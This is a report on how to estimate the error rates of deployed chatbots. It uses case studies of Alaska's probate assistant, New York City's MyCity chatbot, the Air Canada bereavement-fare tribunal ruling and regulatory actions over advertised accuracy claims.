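Results can also differ between kinds of product. NPR and the company NewsGuard asked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the summaries did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*). A company that adds AI summaries to its own search page therefore can't rely on an audit of a chatbot.

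### From an audit's rate to a user's risk

Marking answers by hand takes time, and products change while it happens.

| Audit | Test dates | Publication | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | March to May 2024 | 2024, then a journal in 2025 | Mostly written or adapted to be challenging |
| EBU and BBC | May and June 2025 | October 2025 | Common audience searches |
| BMJ Open study | February 2025 | April 2026 | Designed to invite bad advice |
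| Full Fact | July to September 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Factual questions, repeated daily |

By the time the EBU and BBC published their findings, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. People can also keep citing old figures after the products have changed. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still stated in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Nobody can infer today's rate from tests made in 2024. It is also unsafe to assume that the problem has gone, because a vendor can correct the published examples without fixing similar errors.

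Even a current audit gives a user's risk only if its questions resemble the user's. In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9%, for the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup, to 48%, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. Suppose that a product receives only these two kinds of question. If a share w of them are of the easier kind, then

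overall rate = w × 9% + (1 − w) × 48%

The rate is about 17% when w is 80% and about 40% when w is 20%, although the product has not changed. Outside auditors rarely know w. Magesh and colleagues say that their own figures do not estimate the rate in ordinary use, and that only the providers know what lawyers really ask.

All 2,709 answers in the EBU study respond to the same 30 questions, mostly in translation, so they are weaker evidence about news questions in general than answers to 2,709 different questions would be. A deployer can test a more representative set of questions than an outsider can, because it can see in its own logs what users ask and how often.

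### Court cases and the missing denominator

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, mostly invented citations. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and about three times as many, 2,184, on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

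This does not mean that AI tools became three times as likely to invent a case. A decision reaches the database only after a series of events, and the number of listed cases is roughly

N × h × m × d × r

N is the number of court filings that people prepare with AI, and h is the share of those in which the tool hallucinates. m is the share of filings with hallucinations that people submit without noticing, d is the share of those submitted filings in which a court detects the hallucination and discusses it in a decision, and r is the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds.

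In an invented example with 100,000 filings and shares of 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%, the database would list 700 cases. If the number of filings doubled and courts detected 75% of the errors instead of 50%, the count would triple to 2,100 with h still at 10%. If h also fell to 8%, the count would still rise to 1,680.

Nobody knows the real values, but N has probably grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges who have read about earlier cases may also check citations more often, which would raise d.

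Comparisons within the database have the same weakness. People representing themselves account for 60% of the American cases, according to an analysis reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. This does not show that they make more errors per filing than lawyers, because the number of AI-assisted filings by each group is unknown. The same analysis classed 53% of the errors as invented citations and 26% as misrepresentations of real cases. Invented citations may account for the larger share partly because they are easier to catch.

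The database sometimes names the tool. Two American entries from late April 2026, one with seven invented cases and the other with three, list a LexisNexis product as the tool. These entries are a reason to test such products, but they cannot show whether the hallucination rate is above or below the 17% that Magesh and colleagues measured, because the number of searches that lawyers ran is unknown.

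The total also depends on the rules for inclusion. Charlotin normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he makes some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. A British tracker that reached 100 cases in October 2026 counts both suspected and confirmed cases, according to Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

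A company cannot measure its chatbot's error rate by counting complaints. Complaints may rise because more people use the chatbot, or fall because its errors have become harder to notice. To measure the rate, the company has to check a random sample of all logged answers against their sources, including answers that nobody complained about.

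## Case reports: what was tested before launch

Audits measure how a product performs, but they seldom record what its deployer checked before release. Alaska's court system is an exception, because its staff have described their tests and published the questions. Journalists, auditors, tribunals or regulators find most other failures after launch, and they can often only guess at the cause.

### Alaska's probate assistant

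Relatives who inherit property often have to go through probate, the court process for transferring it from the person who died. Alaska's courts run a free family law helpline, where staff explain forms and procedures. Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, wanted a low-cost chatbot that would do the same for probate. It was meant to match a human facilitator, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit, provided a grant, and LawDroid built the chatbot, called the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA. The team planned to finish in three months but needed more than fifteen.

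Cyberjustice's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that staff turned the court's own guidance into question-and-answer pairs. AVA was supposed to use only these pairs, which should have limited hallucination. In February 2025, 11 months before the launch, Runyon's *Chatbots for justice* described AVA as being in its final testing phase.

Testing and correction took up much of that time. In an early round of 91 questions, AVA inferred incorrect legal principles. When the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but the state has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told NBC News that hallucinations were a problem whichever model the team used. Trial users also said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss, so the team removed AVA's condolences.

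The law school probably came from the model itself, since there was no reason for it to be on the court's pages. A likely explanation is that pages about probate contain little about finding a lawyer, and the model filled the gap instead of declining to answer. *Sufficient Context* found the same behaviour in experiments on other models. If that explanation is right, a simple test would have been to ask questions just outside the guidance, use ordinary software to list every organisation and form named in the answers, and check any name that did not appear on the court's pages. This would have flagged the law school before a lawyer read the answer. The test would not catch wrong legal principles, but it would have left the lawyers free to look for them.

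#### Cutting the test to 16 questions

Team members asked AVA each question, recorded the answer and judged whether it was accurate and clear, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. LawDroid then made corrections and the team tested again. Jeannie Sato, who directs the court's access-to-justice services, told NBC News that running and marking 91 questions took too long, so the team cut the list to 16.

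The expensive part of testing was marking the answers, not computing. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, put the price of 20 queries at about 11 cents in one configuration, so a full run would have cost about 50 cents. If a lawyer needed ten minutes to mark each answer, the long list would take about 15 hours per round and the short one less than three.

The shorter test is also much weaker evidence. The table uses the sample-size formula for expert review and assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask and that the markers miss nothing.

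| Questions | Upper limit on the error rate if no answer is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 5% of answers are wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 56% | 15% |
| 91 | 3% | 99% | 60% |

A system could answer 16 random questions correctly and still get one question in six wrong overall. Marz told NBC News that AVA needed to be "100% accurate", but no sample of questions can establish that.

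But the 16 questions were not random. Sato said that some were questions AVA had answered wrongly, some were complicated, and some were basic ones that the team expected people to ask often. Difficult questions make errors more likely, so a perfect result on them could mean that AVA's error rate on ordinary questions is well below 17%. But LawDroid had used the answers to the test questions to correct AVA, so a perfect result might show only that those corrections worked. Nobody can calculate how far these effects cancel out, so AVA's true error rate after a perfect result could be higher or lower than the 17% that an ideal sample of that size would show. The 91 questions have the same weakness, because staff wrote them and LawDroid corrected AVA against them too.

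The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The long list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 89 numbered questions, but some are repeats, including one about leasing a fishing permit that appears twice in the same words. The list also includes questions that AVA should decline or redirect, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." The short list, also published by Court Leader, has almost none of these; the nearest is about whether a guardian is paid. Rerunning the short list would therefore be unlikely to show that AVA had started answering questions outside its subject, which is the kind of error behind its answer about the law school. Neither list includes a question about where to get legal help.

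Both lists also contain only single questions, but AVA is designed to ask users for details, such as the value of the estate, before it answers. A test of the finished product would need to continue the conversation past the first question.

The short list is reasonable for routine checks, which Martin expects to need regularly as developers retire old models and release new ones. The team could also have kept the long list and run it after every change, using another model to pick out answers that differed in substance from the last approved version and having lawyers read only those. For a final test before launch, self-help staff could have collected real probate questions for a few weeks and set aside a random selection that LawDroid never saw.

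#### After the launch

By the time AVA went live in January 2026, Marz had lowered the goal. She told NBC News that the team was not confident a chatbot could do what the human facilitators do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that the court kept its warnings even after careful testing. On its public page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System tells users that AVA may make mistakes and that they should check the linked court pages. It also states that AVA uses no other sources, a rule the team had struggled to enforce.

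NBC News and Court Leader's Advantage give no score for either list, so their reports don't show how often AVA was wrong when it launched. The court keeps transcripts of users' questions and AVA's answers. According to its page, an outside organisation might audit the transcripts and publish a report.

Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues worked with Nevada's court administrators to audit the courts' chatbot for family law and probate (*Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, 2026). They rated answers from 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026). About 46% were correct and gave the user a next step, and 1% could have caused harm if followed. The other 53% included correct answers that missed the top rating because they gave no next step.

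### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with rules and permits. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. About six months later, reporters asked it ordinary legal questions. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants because of their source of income. Both are illegal, with rare exceptions for landlords. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that it also said a business could fire a worker who complained about sexual harassment and could serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

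It is still unclear what the city tested before launch. When a council member asked in October 2024, an official from the city's technology office said he would have to check with the team (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). The office gave the New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the summary lacked the detail needed to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The office replied that it already tested the chatbot by deliberately trying to make it fail.

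Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered questions about the cause, according to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. A weak model was plausibly part of it. The city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told the council that the first version ran on GPT-3.5 and that the city moved to GPT-4 in summer 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). In British Columbia, the developers of the legal information chatbot Beagle+ measured 70% accuracy with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4, according to Cyberjustice. If MyCity's first version was also right 70% of the time, testing it on ten random questions would have had a 97% chance of exposing at least one error.

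The search may also have missed the page about tips, which city staff could have checked by pasting that page into the prompt.

An affordable test would have started with 20 things for which the city penalises businesses. Testers would have asked more than once, in a shop owner's words, whether each was allowed. Staff at the agencies that enforce these rules could have marked most answers without looking anything up. The reporters did something similar without internal access to the system.

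In March 2024, before the first press report, the commissioner for small businesses praised the chatbot at a panel discussion. He mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a passenger and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). After the reports, Mayor Eric Adams argued that finding faults in public was how new technology improved. Fraser told the council that the city had checked every instance in which someone had asked the reported questions, and that other problems were rare. That may be true of average use, but an owner who asks about tips could still get a wrong answer.

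The city also put a stronger warning on the page, telling users not to treat answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. The city would have found this contradiction by asking that one question itself.

#### From wrong answers to missing ones

The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions that the chatbot would accept. By 2025, the chatbot was failing to answer questions it was meant to cover. The technology office reviewed 48 user questions that it should have answered and found that it had not answered 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. When the Comptroller's auditors asked about putting out a restaurant's trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. It also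 failed on a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors changed this to "5 year old kid". People still learning English are the most likely to run into this fault, and a test written only by fluent officials would miss it.

The city and its auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, partly because they used different denominators. The technology office put accuracy above 95% and hallucinations at nearly zero. The Comptroller found that the office had divided by the number of recorded prompts, and that dividing by the number of questions users asked gave an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office's reports for that month also listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some in their own tests.

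The feedback figures differ even more. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller reported this as 71% dissatisfaction. The city reported negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who rate answers are not typical users. City staff could have settled the dispute by checking a random sample of the logged answers to estimate the error rate.

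In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February, after more than two years of public use, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test" had ended.

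### Air Canada and responsibility for a chatbot's answers

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight after his grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the airline's chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling if he applied within 90 days, and linked to its bereavement travel page. That page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied for the difference and was refused. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the page, according to Business Law Today.

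In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot made an untrue or misleading statement, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

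Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called the idea remarkable. It reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site less than another.

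Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains that the decision extends earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Its authority is limited because this tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Still, it is a warning to any deployer that relies on links and a request to double-check, since Air Canada lost even though its chatbot linked to the correct rule. Another tribunal might decide differently if the warning to users were clearer. Claims against a government follow their own rules.

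The chatbot may not have used a language model, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked. A badly written or outdated script is at least as likely as generated text. If the answer came from a script, the error was in the airline's own content, and a better model would have repeated it.

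The same test would catch either fault. The chatbot linked to the page that contradicted it, so someone at the airline could have compared each answer about refunds with the linked page. This would take perhaps a day for a few dozen policies, and the airline would need to repeat it whenever a policy changed.

### Claims about accuracy

A company can also face legal trouble for what it claims about its system, even if nobody identifies a particular wrong answer.

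Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for clinical staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The state alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would either explain what the measure meant and how the company had calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the figure.

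The settlement does not establish the true rate, and the state published no count of its own. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items without finding a severe error to support the claim. If an item is a whole summary that takes 4.5 minutes to check, one reviewer would need 22,500 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. If an item is a sentence and a summary has 29 of them, as in Asgari and colleagues' notes, about 10,000 summaries would be enough. An advertisement could word both claims the same way, which is a good reason to require a definition of "item".

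A hospital could have run a more modest test before buying. If its doctors had checked 300 random summaries against the records and found no severe errors, they could have ruled out a severe error rate above about 1%, or a somewhat higher rate if they had missed some errors. The hospital would have known what that limit meant, although it is a thousand times higher than the advertised rate.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which produced legal documents such as demand letters. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC's final order, in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and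 stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability and said that the complaint concerned a few hundred customers and services that it had long since discontinued.

The company did not run the test it needed, a blind comparison of the service's documents with those of practising lawyers. At $300 an hour, the $193,000 would have paid for more than 600 hours of marking. The complaint was about the lack of evidence for a claim, so it does not establish how often the documents were wrong.

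In 2025 the FTC applied the same principle to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, the tool had been built for academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it 53% accurate. The order forbids such claims without reliable evidence. Deployers who quote a developer's hallucination rate for their own product risk a similar mistake, because the developer may have measured it on different tasks.

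### What case reports cannot show

A failure becomes a case report when a customer sues, a journalist uncovers it or a regulator investigates. Launches that go reasonably well seldom get this attention. One example is Beagle+, which has answered legal questions in British Columbia since February 2024. During development, it supported the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. Cyberjustice reports that the team corrected this and that legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 conversations. The developers put its accuracy at 99%. Even the harmful answers from Nevada's chatbot are known mainly because the courts invited an auditor to examine it.

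Case reports cannot show what share of launches fail or prove that testing prevents failure. New York produced almost no record of its testing, and DoNotPay had done little testing, according to the FTC, but nobody has counted the deployers that tested just as little and had no trouble. A fair comparison would need a list of launches drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

Hindsight also makes the missing tests look more obvious than they were. A tester in 2022 would have had no particular reason to choose the bereavement fare policy in *Moffatt* over all the others, and would have found the error only by working through every refund rule. Few officials would have thought to ask about rat-bitten cheese either.

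The deployers that look hardest for errors have the most to report. Outsiders know that Alaska's court chatbot referred to a non-existent law school in the state because the team found the error before launch and talked about it, which led to a headline that the project "didn't go smoothly". A court that had released the same chatbot after three months, without asking the question that exposed the error, would not have known about it or been able to report it.
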